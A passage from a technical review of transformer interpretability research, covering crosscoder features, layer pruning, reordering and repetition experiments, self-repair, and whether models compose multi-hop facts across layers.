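Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually. Their directions were more stable than expected by chance but still drifted substantially, even where the features remained strong. Lindsey and colleagues, who describe these results as preliminary, infer that the residual connections do not simply relay the features. A gradual rise might mean that several layers build a feature together, or that one layer creates it and the next amplifies it.

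A shared dictionary also favours finding shared features. If the number of features is limited, merging two that usually occur together leaves room for another, even if the model computes them separately. *fmxcoders* (2026) found evidence of this bias in crosscoders on GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Gemma 2 2B. The directions of standard crosscoder features had similar lengths at all layers, but the features' activations depended on only two layers on average. Long directions at ten layers therefore don't show that the crosscoder detects the feature at all ten. The paper's own version ignores random layers during training, which pushes features to draw on more layers. This version roughly doubled the paper's measure of how widely features draw on the layers.

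The bias may also make new features harder to recognise. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues used crosscoders to compare two models and found that features exclusive to one model tended to respond to many unrelated things. Features exclusive to one layer might have the same problem, though they did not test this.

### The stream as a trajectory

Other researchers follow the whole stream vector through the layers without dividing it into features. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded the stream before each attention sublayer and each MLP of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of 1,000 text samples. For most entries of the stream, values at successive points had correlations above 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlations rose with depth. The size of the change in the vector between successive points also grew,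 especially in the last third of the model.

The residual connections alone would produce high correlations. By the formula above, a sublayer could add values that are uncorrelated with the old ones and have three quarters of their spread, and the correlation would still be 1 / √(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8. The same caution applies to the finding, summarised in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026), that a linear map converts one layer's vectors almost perfectly into the next layer's, because copying is itself a linear map.

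Fernando and Guitchounts also moved the residual stream to different points on a plane that captures its two main directions of variation, then let the remaining layers run. After changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, the stream tended to return towards its usual path, while changes at layers 0 and 31 often left it far from that path. They suggest that the model may correct its own errors.

A return to the usual path would fit refinement, but may have a simpler explanation. Later layers write larger vectors, and if these have a similar average for most inputs, they would pull the stream back towards the typical path without correcting anything specific to the text. The experiment used one prompt, and a path drawn in two dimensions can look normal even if the features that distinguish this prompt from others are gone. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory*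 (2026) also argues that the movement from layer to layer is not enough to determine what a model computes.

### Comparing what an MLP reads with what it writes

One way to avoid counting copied features is to examine only what a sublayer adds. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder to read the residual stream before an MLP and reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. Because the residual connection bypasses the MLP, a feature can appear in the MLP's output only if the MLP wrote it there.

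The features fell into three clear groups: those only in the stream, those only in the output, and those in both. The output-only features are the best evidence here for newly computed features. One of them responded to words that express uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were features for the individual words. Lindsey and colleagues say that new features were often more abstract than their inputs, as this one was, but they did not measure how often.

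Features that appear both before and after the MLP fit refinement better, but their directions in the two places were only weakly similar. An MLP that strengthens or weakens an existing feature should write along that feature's direction. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs instead relay many features along new directions, which would also explain the drift across layers.

The links between old and new features come from the crosscoder's weights, not the MLP's. They show which earlier features predict a new one, but the MLP may use different ones to compute it.

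## What happens when layers are removed, reordered or repeated?

Researchers can also test how layers depend on each other by changing which layers of a trained model run and in what order, which doesn't require identifying any features. When Lad and colleagues deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers, most of the language models' predictions stayed the same. Changing many layers at once hurts performance more, and how much depends heavily on the task.

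### Rearranging the middle layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) tried six ways of running the middle layers of a transformer. They worked mainly with the 32-layer Llama2-7B and the 24-layer version of BERT. They left the first and last few layers in place and did not retrain the Llama model. The table lists the six variants from least to most harmful.

| Variant | How the middle layers run |
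|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All at once on the same input, with their outputs averaged, three times over |
| Random order | One after another in a shuffled order |
| Reverse order | One after another from last to first |
| Parallel | All at once on the same input, with their outputs averaged, a single time |
| Skip | Not at all |
| Repeat | The centre layer runs in place of each of them |

Sun and colleagues measured Llama2-7B by its median score on five benchmarks, scaled so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the intact model's score. In every variant except the last, the score fell gradually as they changed more layers. Running layers in the wrong order gave better scores than skipping them, so a middle layer can still be useful when it runs earlier or later than normal.

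Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one quickly reduced the score to guessing level. The stream drifted further from its usual values with each repetition, much as activations exploded when Jastrzębski and colleagues repeated the last block of a ResNet. If all the middle layers applied the same correction, as in the second toy network from the first section, the copies should have done little harm. So the middle layers do different things, even though they can work on each other's inputs.

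For most variants, scores fell fastest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. GSM8K was also the only benchmark on which parallel layers failed abruptly. In one problem, the parallel version of Llama2-7B correctly set up the multiplication of $16.50 by 3 but got $50.50 instead of $49.50.

Skipping the same share of layers had similar effects in Llama2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mistral-7B behaved like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to layer reordering.

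### What reordering says about the order of layers

A model can still work after its layers are shuffled, even if its computation has steps that must happen in a fixed order. Suppose a task takes two steps, and that four of the middle layers can each do step 1 and four others can each do step 2. Shuffling these layers breaks the computation only if all the step 2 layers end up before all the step 1 layers, which happens in one of 70 arrangements. If only one layer could do each step, half of all arrangements would break it. So robustness to shuffling is evidence against a strict order of single layers, but not against an order of groups of layers.

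Reversing the layers is a harder test because it always puts the later group first. Llama2-7B did worse in reverse order than in random order, but its performance declined only gradually. This is evidence that many benchmark questions need few dependent steps in the middle layers. It doesn't show that a late layer could replace an early one, because these variants leave the layers at both ends in place. When Sun and colleagues skipped single layers or swapped neighbouring ones throughout Llama2-7B, the model still performed well unless the change involved the first or last few layers.

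Running the layers in parallel goes further still, since no middle layer can then use another's result. For M middle layers with contributions f_i, the stream becomes

h + (1/M) Σ f_i(h)

Apart from the factor 1/M, this keeps only the part of Dherin and Munn's expansion in which every block acts on the original input. Solving GSM8K problems seems to require the rest of the expansion.

Looping the parallel layers improved the results, and the best number of passes rose roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, M. Sun and colleagues had expected looping to help because some layers may contribute only once they receive the right input, as a painter might add wheels only after seeing the body of a car. But averaging also divides each layer's contribution by M, so about M passes would restore the contribution to its original size even if no layer depended on another. Summing the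 contributions instead of averaging them would help to separate the two explanations.

### How many deep layers can a model lose?

Engineers remove, or prune, layers to make models cheaper to run. They usually choose layers that change the stream least. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − E[cos(h(l), h(l+1))]

BI is averaged over the tokens in a sample of text, and the layers with the lowest scores are removed first. Like CKA, BI can miss small but important contributions. If a layer adds a vector at right angles to the residual stream and a tenth as long, its BI is only 0.005, even if that vector decides the answer.

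The architecture also partly explains the low scores in deep layers. Men and colleagues show that in a pre-norm transformer with random weights, the residual stream grows with depth while each layer's contribution stays about the same size, so later layers change the stream's direction less. The stream is therefore similar at neighbouring deep layers even before the model has learned any refinement.

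Removing 9 of the 32 layers of Llama2-7B without retraining had very uneven effects:

| Benchmark | Task | Intact | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Choose among four answers to an exam question | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| XSum | Write a one-sentence summary | 19.4 | 0.7 |

Removing a quarter of the layers did less harm to the 13-billion-parameter version, whose XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues also replaced the smaller model's missing layers with lightweight MLPs and retrained it, but this raised its XSum score only to 4.9.

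Multiple-choice scores can hide severe damage. In a compressed version of Llama2-7B, removing nine layers raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8, while the MMLU score stayed at about 43. To answer correctly, a model only has to give the right letter the highest logit. If the other three letters have equal logits and the right letter's is 2 higher, its probability among the four is 71%. If the lead falls to 0.5, the probability drops to 35%, but the model still answers correctly.

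Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a block of n consecutive layers. They chose the block with the smallest angle between the stream as it enters and as it leaves, measured at the last token of each text. They then "healed" the model by briefly training only a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

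As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly steady up to a threshold and then dropped to the level of random guessing. The threshold was 45–55% of the layers for Llama-2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and about 20% for Qwen models. Healing raised these thresholds only slightly, but it greatly improved the prediction of ordinary text. After healing, the loss rose slowly and steadily with each increase in the number of layers removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

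A simpler rule, keeping the last layer and deleting the ones just before it, worked nearly as well after healing but poorly without it. Men and colleagues found that the last layer matters mainly because of its MLP. Removing that MLP raised the perplexity of Llama2-7B from 7.6 to 12.4, while removing the layer's attention raised it only to 7.7.

These deletions don't test whether order matters, because the remaining layers still run in their original order. Healing also makes the results harder to interpret, because the remaining layers can learn to do some of the missing layers' work. Kim and colleagues, cited in *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), found that which layers of Llama and Qwen models look redundant changes substantially with the objective used to select them.

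### Which abilities fail first?

Gromov and colleagues suspected that deep layers matter either for reasoning or for writing many tokens before an answer. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag declined as soon as they removed layers. MMLU scores held up, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. They took this as initial evidence that deep layers help with reasoning and matter less for stored knowledge. But the label "reasoning" is imprecise, since Sun and colleagues count HellaSwag among the tasks that depend on meaning and are less sensitive to layer order.

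Newer models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning are more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from two such models, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and gave them between 512 and 8,192 tokens for reasoning. The intact models solved more problems when they had more tokens. Removing two or three layers from Qwen3-8B sharply reduced its accuracy, and extra tokens then barely helped. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of removing one layer. Its introduction describes a collapse on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, but in the detailed results the model still improved with more tokens.

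When Wang and colleagues removed just one layer from s1.1-7B, the one with the lowest BI, the share of answers stuck in a verbatim loop rose from 30% to 83%. Training the pruned models on up to 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated these loops but didn't restore the benefit of longer thinking. Wang and colleagues note that retraining on a much larger scale might restore it.

Long answers could be fragile just because errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time. At 99% per step, this falls to about 37%. Pruning might therefore damage each step only slightly, and the collapse would then be little evidence of how computation is divided among the layers.

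Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, show that errors building up over a long answer only partly explain the harm from removing layers. They gave models 200 problems with one-digit answers, such as "(7 + 5) − 6", and checked only the first token of each answer, so errors had no chance to build up. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B still substantially lowered its accuracy. The same loss could explain many of the pruned model's failures on GSM8K.

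Removing certain single layers also sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, though the layers differed between Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B often failed to match parentheses in its code. Removing one layer mostly had little effect on XSum summaries. The models still wrote fluently after some of the removals that most harmed their GSM8K results, so garbled text does not fully explain those failures.

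Retraining pruned models restored knowledge more easily than the ability to calculate. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama's layers and trained the model on answers written by the intact version. It regained about 91% of its original performance on multiple-choice benchmarks but only 63% on tasks that required generating text. Training all the weights on GSM8K math problems raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K from 0.9% after pruning to 51.5% at best, compared with 79.3% originally. Qwen's accuracy rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning.

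One pruned model, Minitron, has half the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and received far more training, about 94 billion tokens after pruning. The unpruned Llama got 58% of the one-digit problems right. Accuracy fell to 13% after pruning, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit, and the additional training did not restore it. The comparison is only suggestive, because Minitron's developers used a different method and reported better results after further training on mathematics and code.

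### Running a block of layers twice

If layers refine an estimate, running some of them again might improve it. Lad and colleagues found that repeating late layers could raise benchmark scores. *CircuitProbe* (2026) cites experiments by Ng in which duplicating certain layers, with no training, improved reasoning scores by 5–16%. The layers that helped were layers 7 to 9 in Qwen2.5-32B and layers 12 to 14 in Devstral-24B. No known rule connects their location to a model's depth, width or training data.

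A 40-layer model has 820 possible blocks of consecutive layers. The block that scores best on one benchmark will do so partly by luck, so a gain is convincing only if it also appears on questions that were not used to choose the block.

*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports "modest but consistent accuracy gains" from repeating a chosen range of layers in models with frozen weights. The method blends the old and new states to keep the stream stable. But when Sun and colleagues ran layers of Llama2-7B two or three times without averaging or blending, the model did worse than the intact version.

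A gain from repeating a block of layers is consistent with refinement, but it can also come from composition. On the second pass, the block's first layer can use what its last layer wrote on the first pass, so a chain of steps too long for one pass might fit into two.

### How later layers compensate for missing ones

Removing a layer can appear harmless because other layers compensate for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model answering factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with the output it produces for another prompt.

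If later layers also rely on a layer's output, removing that layer should usually lower the answer's score by at least the layer's direct effect. In most layers and on most prompts, the score fell by less. In one example, the attention sublayer in layer 20 raised the score much more after the researchers disabled the one in layer 18. Some later MLPs, which normally lowered the score, also lowered it less. The model was trained without dropout, so it had not been trained to work with missing components.

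In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads while models processed ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head raised the correct token's score.

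Part of this repair needs no response from later layers. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so the last normalisation step divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, and DE is the direct effect, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose the correct token's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalisation alone restores 0.19 of the lost 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. Another part comes from MLP units that normally cancel some of what the head writes and cancel less when it is gone.

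Rushing and Nanda argue, more speculatively, that iterative inference would predict self-repair. If later layers correct whatever error remains, removing a contribution leaves them a larger error to correct. Consistent with this, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer sometimes partly restored a contribution they had removed. But self-repair could also occur in a hierarchy, if a backup component took over the missing function. McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether the later layer replaced only the lost score or also the features that the disabled layer would have supplied to other layers.

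### Does robustness imply refinement?

If removing a layer does little harm, the layer may have added a small correction, as the refinement account predicts. It may also have done something the benchmark doesn't require, or been one of several layers with a shared function, like the four corner layers in the first section's twelve-layer square detector.

In Gromov and colleagues' results, MMLU scores barely change until many layers have been removed, and then collapse. The collapse could mean that the model has lost such a group, but it could also come from gradual damage, because a multiple-choice answer stays right until another option becomes more probable. After healing, the model's loss rises steadily as more layers are removed, which fits the second explanation better.

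The arithmetic failures are stronger evidence that some layers are specialised. Removing one middle layer of Llama makes the model worse at a simple calculation with a single-token answer, so the remaining layers do not fully compensate. The failures do not show whether the missing layer supplied an intermediate result to later layers or adjusted the answer's score directly.

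## Do later layers build on intermediate results?

Removing one middle layer can make a language model worse at simple arithmetic, but this doesn't show whether later layers depend on a result from the missing one. Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a better test. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would work out that the state is Texas and then recall that its capital is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question, because it links two facts, and they call Texas the bridge entity. If a transformer identifies Texas in one layer and a later layer uses it to find Austin, this is composition. But a transformer could also answer correctly by associating Dallas directly with Austin.

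### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers it correctly. They first trained a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features replace the MLP units. These features resemble those of a sparse autoencoder, but they reproduce the MLPs' outputs instead of their inputs. For each prompt, the replacement model uses the original model's attention weights and adds an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce.

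The researchers then drew an attribution graph, which has a node for each active feature and an edge wherever one feature affects another. They deleted the weak nodes and edges and grouped features with related meanings by hand. The graph for the Dallas prompt contained these connections:

| From | To |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" |
| "capital" | "say a capital", a group that promotes the names of capitals |
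| "Texas" and "say a capital" | "say Austin", and the output "Austin" directly |
| "Dallas" | The output "Austin" directly |

So the model combines a two-step computation through Texas with a shortcut that bypasses it.

To check the graph against the original model, Lindsey and colleagues set groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but hardly changed "Texas". When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't produce that answer, so later features must have used the state to find the capital.

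The swap doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on Texas, because the shortcut also favours "Austin". Setting features to a negative multiple is also a bigger change than removing them. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer match the graph by design and don't test its connections. The change in the model's output is therefore the best evidence.

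The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts that Lindsey and colleagues tried, and they published successful cases. Its graphs also can't show why a head attends to one token and not another, because the replacement model copies the attention weights. The number of steps in a graph doesn't equal the number of layers involved, since a feature can act directly on another one many layers later.

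### Where the second hop takes place

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same two steps in six models from the Llama and Pythia families. One of their prompts is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They started with 82,020 such prompts and tried to exclude those that a model could answer through a shortcut. For example, they dropped this prompt for any model that still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is".

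They read the residual stream with Patchscopes, which inserts a vector from one prompt into a second prompt, in place of a dummy word that the model has to describe. If the model then writes about John Lennon, the vector encodes him. The table gives the average layer at which this first worked, for questions the models answered correctly.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the last token of "Imagine" | Answer, at the last token of the prompt |
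|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On average, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in every model, although the gap in Llama 3 70B was less than four layers. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity for 46–75% of the questions and the answer for 71–86%, so the two average layers come from partly different sets of questions. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from "Imagine" to the last token over seven layers at a time. With this and two other methods, they detected information about the first hop passing to the last token in 78–97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

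This order could explain why models fail at two-hop questions even when they have stored both facts. If the first hop finishes late, the remaining layers may not store the fact needed for the second. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later on average when the answer was wrong. To test the explanation, Biran and colleagues copied the stream vector at one token from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue from there. This "back-patching" runs the vector through the earlier layers again. It corrected 32–66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token.

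However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the corrections may be luck. Back-patching also gives the model another chance to resolve the first hop, so a success doesn't prove that the second hop started too late.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar sequence using the logit lens. At layer 5 of the model it examines, the probability of the bridge entity is already high at the word for the first relation. The probability of the answer begins to rise after that layer, at the word for the second relation.

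### Learning three and four hops

Models can learn longer chains if their training includes enough examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The training also included questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", with answers but no intermediate steps. The test questions combined the same facts in ways absent from training.

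In the larger version of the task, with 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 training questions were enough for a model to learn the two-hop task. The three-hop task needed ten times as many, and the four-hop task a hundred times as many. Most of this increase comes from the growth in the number of possible relation sequences, from 20² = 400 for two hops to 20⁴ = 160,000 for four. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, a model learned the four-hop task from 20,000 questions.

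Linear probes on a successful four-hop model found the intermediate people in order, with later ones in deeper layers. Yao and colleagues also derived a lower bound suggesting that the number of layers needed for this kind of lookup grows in proportion to the number of hops. These models fit the strict hierarchical prediction more closely than any of the evidence from pretrained models does. But their training consisted of little besides these lookups, which strongly favored developing such a chain.

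### Answers that appear before the bridge

In pretrained models, the answer to a longer question can appear at an earlier layer than an intermediate result. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE, a set of factual questions with two to four hops. It examined questions that a model answered correctly and whose separate facts the model could also recall. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity of a two-hop question first appeared at the subject at layer 4.6 on average, and the final answer at the last token at layer 10.1. With four hops, the answer appeared at layer 4.2 and the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

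A model can't derive an answer from a bridge entity it hasn't yet identified. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts loosely related to the words of the question, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects from them. Early recall of the answer would act like intuition. It affected the final choice more in GPT-J, the weaker model, and for questions with more hops.

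The result is weaker evidence against composition than it seems. Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, though Liu and colleagues still found the inversion in Llama 3 8B's four-hop questions after filtering out doubtful readings. Keeping only the questions the model answered correctly also doesn't rule out shortcuts. For example, if a question's wording suggests a particular country, that country could appear in early layers without the model following any chain of facts. The model might still go through the chain in later layers and confirm that answer, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku used both the route through Texas and the direct link to Austin.

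### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues looked for composition across whole models instead of tracing individual circuits. They mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and used only ten math problems from GSM8K for most measurements.

They first measured how much each layer changes the residual stream, dividing the length of its contribution by the length of its input:

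‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers. In a pre-norm transformer, the stream grows gradually with depth, which should make the ratio decline gradually. The sudden drop therefore suggests that the layers before and after it do different work.

The cosine similarity between each layer's contribution and the residual stream it receives also changed near the middle of the model. It was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive for a short stretch, and then mostly negative until about halfway, when it turned positive. Csordás and colleagues interpret a cosine of zero as writing new features, a negative one as erasing features, and a positive one as strengthening them. On this reading, the second half of the model mostly strengthens existing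 features.

As they acknowledge, the cosine misses new features if a layer also strengthens old ones. Suppose a layer adds (1, 3) to a stream of (10, 0). The cosine between the two is 1/√10, or about 0.32, which looks like strengthening, although most of the layer's contribution is in a direction the stream did not use before.

### How skipping a layer affects later layers

To test whether later layers depend on earlier ones, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer, s, and recorded how the contribution of each later layer changed. Write c(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) for the normal contribution of layer l, and c̄(l) for its contribution when layer s is missing. The effect of s on l is

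‖c(l) − c̄(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

For example, if layer 20 normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer 10 is missing, the difference is (0, 3) and the effect is 3/5 = 0.6. A value of zero means layer 20 adds the same vector with or without layer 10. The researchers took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the outputs of many later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers after it but changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the later layers seem to work largely independently of each other. Logit lens readings also began to approach the final prediction at about the middle of the model.

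Csordás and colleagues describe the second half of the layers as refining the prediction. The independence of these layers fits ensemble averaging better than iterative estimation, because a layer that corrects the current estimate should change its output when an earlier correction is missing. Even a small relative change in output could matter, however, if it lies along a direction that determines the answer.

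Another version of the experiment skipped a layer only at tokens up to some position and measured the effect only at later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. This suggests that layers in the second half don't compute results that later tokens reuse. Part of the difference between the two halves comes from the architecture, because a layer can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and a late layer has fewer of these. But layer 45 of 80 has 35 layers above it, so this can't explain why the effect was so weak from the middle onwards.

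The researchers also removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer, without letting the change spread further. This revealed strong direct effects between scattered pairs of layers, often far apart, including some that resembled induction heads. So the model does compose results across layers, but mostly in particular pairs.

### Do harder problems use later layers?

To summarise how late the useful layers are, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score. If e(l) is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later tokens, the score is

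d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

In a three-layer model with effects of 4, 2 and 1, d = (1×4 + 2×2 + 3×1) / 7 ≈ 1.6. If harder problems increased the third layer's effect to 4, d would rise to 2.

It did not rise in Llama 3.1 70B with the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, or with the number of hops in MQuAKE. Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen 3 models gave the same result. But the researchers used only 20 problems for each level of difficulty or number of hops, so they could have missed a small increase.

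They also examined individual prompts by replacing the stream vector at one token and layer with an average vector that contains no information about the prompt. If the replacement stops affecting the answer from some layer on, those layers no longer use the information about the prompt at that position. In an arithmetic problem with several steps, every token of the problem remained important until about the middle of the Llama models. The numbers needed for later steps would have remained important for longer if the model computed the result of one step before using the input to the next, but they did not. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question.

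Qwen 3 32B, a model in the appendix, behaves differently. It uses all its layers, and its later layers are more important than its early ones. The early layers hardly build on each other's results from previous tokens. The model begins to combine information across tokens around layer 40, and a single layer moves most of that information. Its depth score still did not rise with difficulty, so a model can use its later layers heavily without using more of them for harder problems.

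### Larger models and training for long reasoning

If a deeper model computes things that a shallower one can't, its later activations should be hard to predict from the shallower model's. Csordás and colleagues tested this with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Layers at about the same relative depth matched best. For example, layer 14 of the small model corresponded roughly to layer 24 of the large one. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

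This result comes from a single pair of models, and even the best match may be poor. The larger model could have new features in every layer that none of the maps predict, and the matches would still follow the same diagonal. The relative error over the whole vector also depends mostly on its largest components, so it could miss a small feature that matters for a hard problem.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They defined effective depth in three ways:

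- the layer at which the average cosine between contributions and the stream turns from negative to positive;
- the layer at which the KL divergence between the logit lens reading and the final output falls below half its maximum;
- the layer at which the overlap between their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3.

The table gives effective depth as a share of all layers for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K.

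| Model | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The turning point under the cosine definition moves from layer 20 in the smallest model to layer 46 in the largest, but its relative position hardly changes. The logit lens measures rise slightly with model size. The three definitions also give different values for the effective fraction of a model, ranging from 0.69 to 0.96 for the 14B model. They mark where the model starts strengthening existing features or where its prediction becomes readable, but composition may end at a different layer.

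Hu and colleagues also examined versions of these models that DeepSeek had trained to write long chains of reasoning. This training did not consistently increase effective depth. By the cosine definition, the 14B model's value on GSM8K stayed at 0.65, and the 32B model's fell from 0.73 to 0.67. The improvement in reasoning therefore seems to come from writing more tokens rather than from deeper computation per token.

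Effective depth also did not rise steadily as the tasks got harder, from HellaSwag to GSM8K to AIME. But Hu and colleagues admit that the measures can be unstable. For the 1.5B reasoning model, the KL definition put effective depth at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME.

### Can training make a model use more depth?

Csordás and colleagues asked whether the fixed depth comes from the architecture or from training on ordinary text. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic, the later layers seemed to become more important, but in individual problems the change affected only the last one or two tokens before the answer.

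They also trained models with 244 million parameters from scratch on the same kind of arithmetic. Some learned to predict both the questions and the answers, and others only the answers. The researchers report in the main text that all these models used more depth for later steps, but the detailed results are less uniform. An ordinary transformer trained to predict both left the second half of its layers mostly unused, much like Llama, while one trained to predict only the answers used considerably more layers. The researchers suggest that predicting the questions, which are largely random, takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to calculate.

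A model that shares weights between layers used more depth even when it had to predict the questions. On problems longer than those in training, its accuracy was 36% if it had also learned to predict the questions and 63% if it had not. The ordinary transformer's accuracy was 41% if it had learned to predict them and 48% if it had not. The comparisons of depth rest on four examples that the researchers inspected by eye, so they show only that a transformer can learn to use its later layers on some problems.

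### Family stories with two to ten hops

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies couldn't isolate the effect of difficulty. Competition mathematics problems differ from grade-school problems in many ways besides difficulty, and averaging over a long answer can hide the few tokens that need a deep computation. If a model writes out its steps, a harder problem may also need more tokens but no more layers per token.

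The prompts were short stories that end just before a family relation. One begins "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth" and ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the model has to predict "daughter". Each extra sentence adds one hop. The answer is always a single token, which the model has to work out in a single pass through its layers.

In most of the smaller pretrained models, family relations began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of the number of hops. In some of the larger ones, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for easier stories. This partly contradicts Hu and colleagues, who found no consistent effect of difficulty in the Qwen 2.5 models they tested, including an instruction-tuned 7B version.

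Curth and colleagues then used activation patching to follow information about each relation. They changed one relation in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and restored a single stream vector from the original run. Let D be the score of the original prediction minus the score of the new one. The share of the original prediction that the patch recovers is

(D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

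If D is 4 in the original run, −2 after the change and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or one half. When restoring the changed word no longer helps, its information has already moved to other tokens. The information has reached the last token when restoring that token is enough.

In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers. On average, it also reached the last token earlier, but not in stories with a wider range of relations. So pretrained models spread the work over more layers for longer chains, but mainly by starting earlier. They combined the relations in little consistent order, though they tended to add the last one last. Stories with more hops also contain more text, so part of the effect could come from length.

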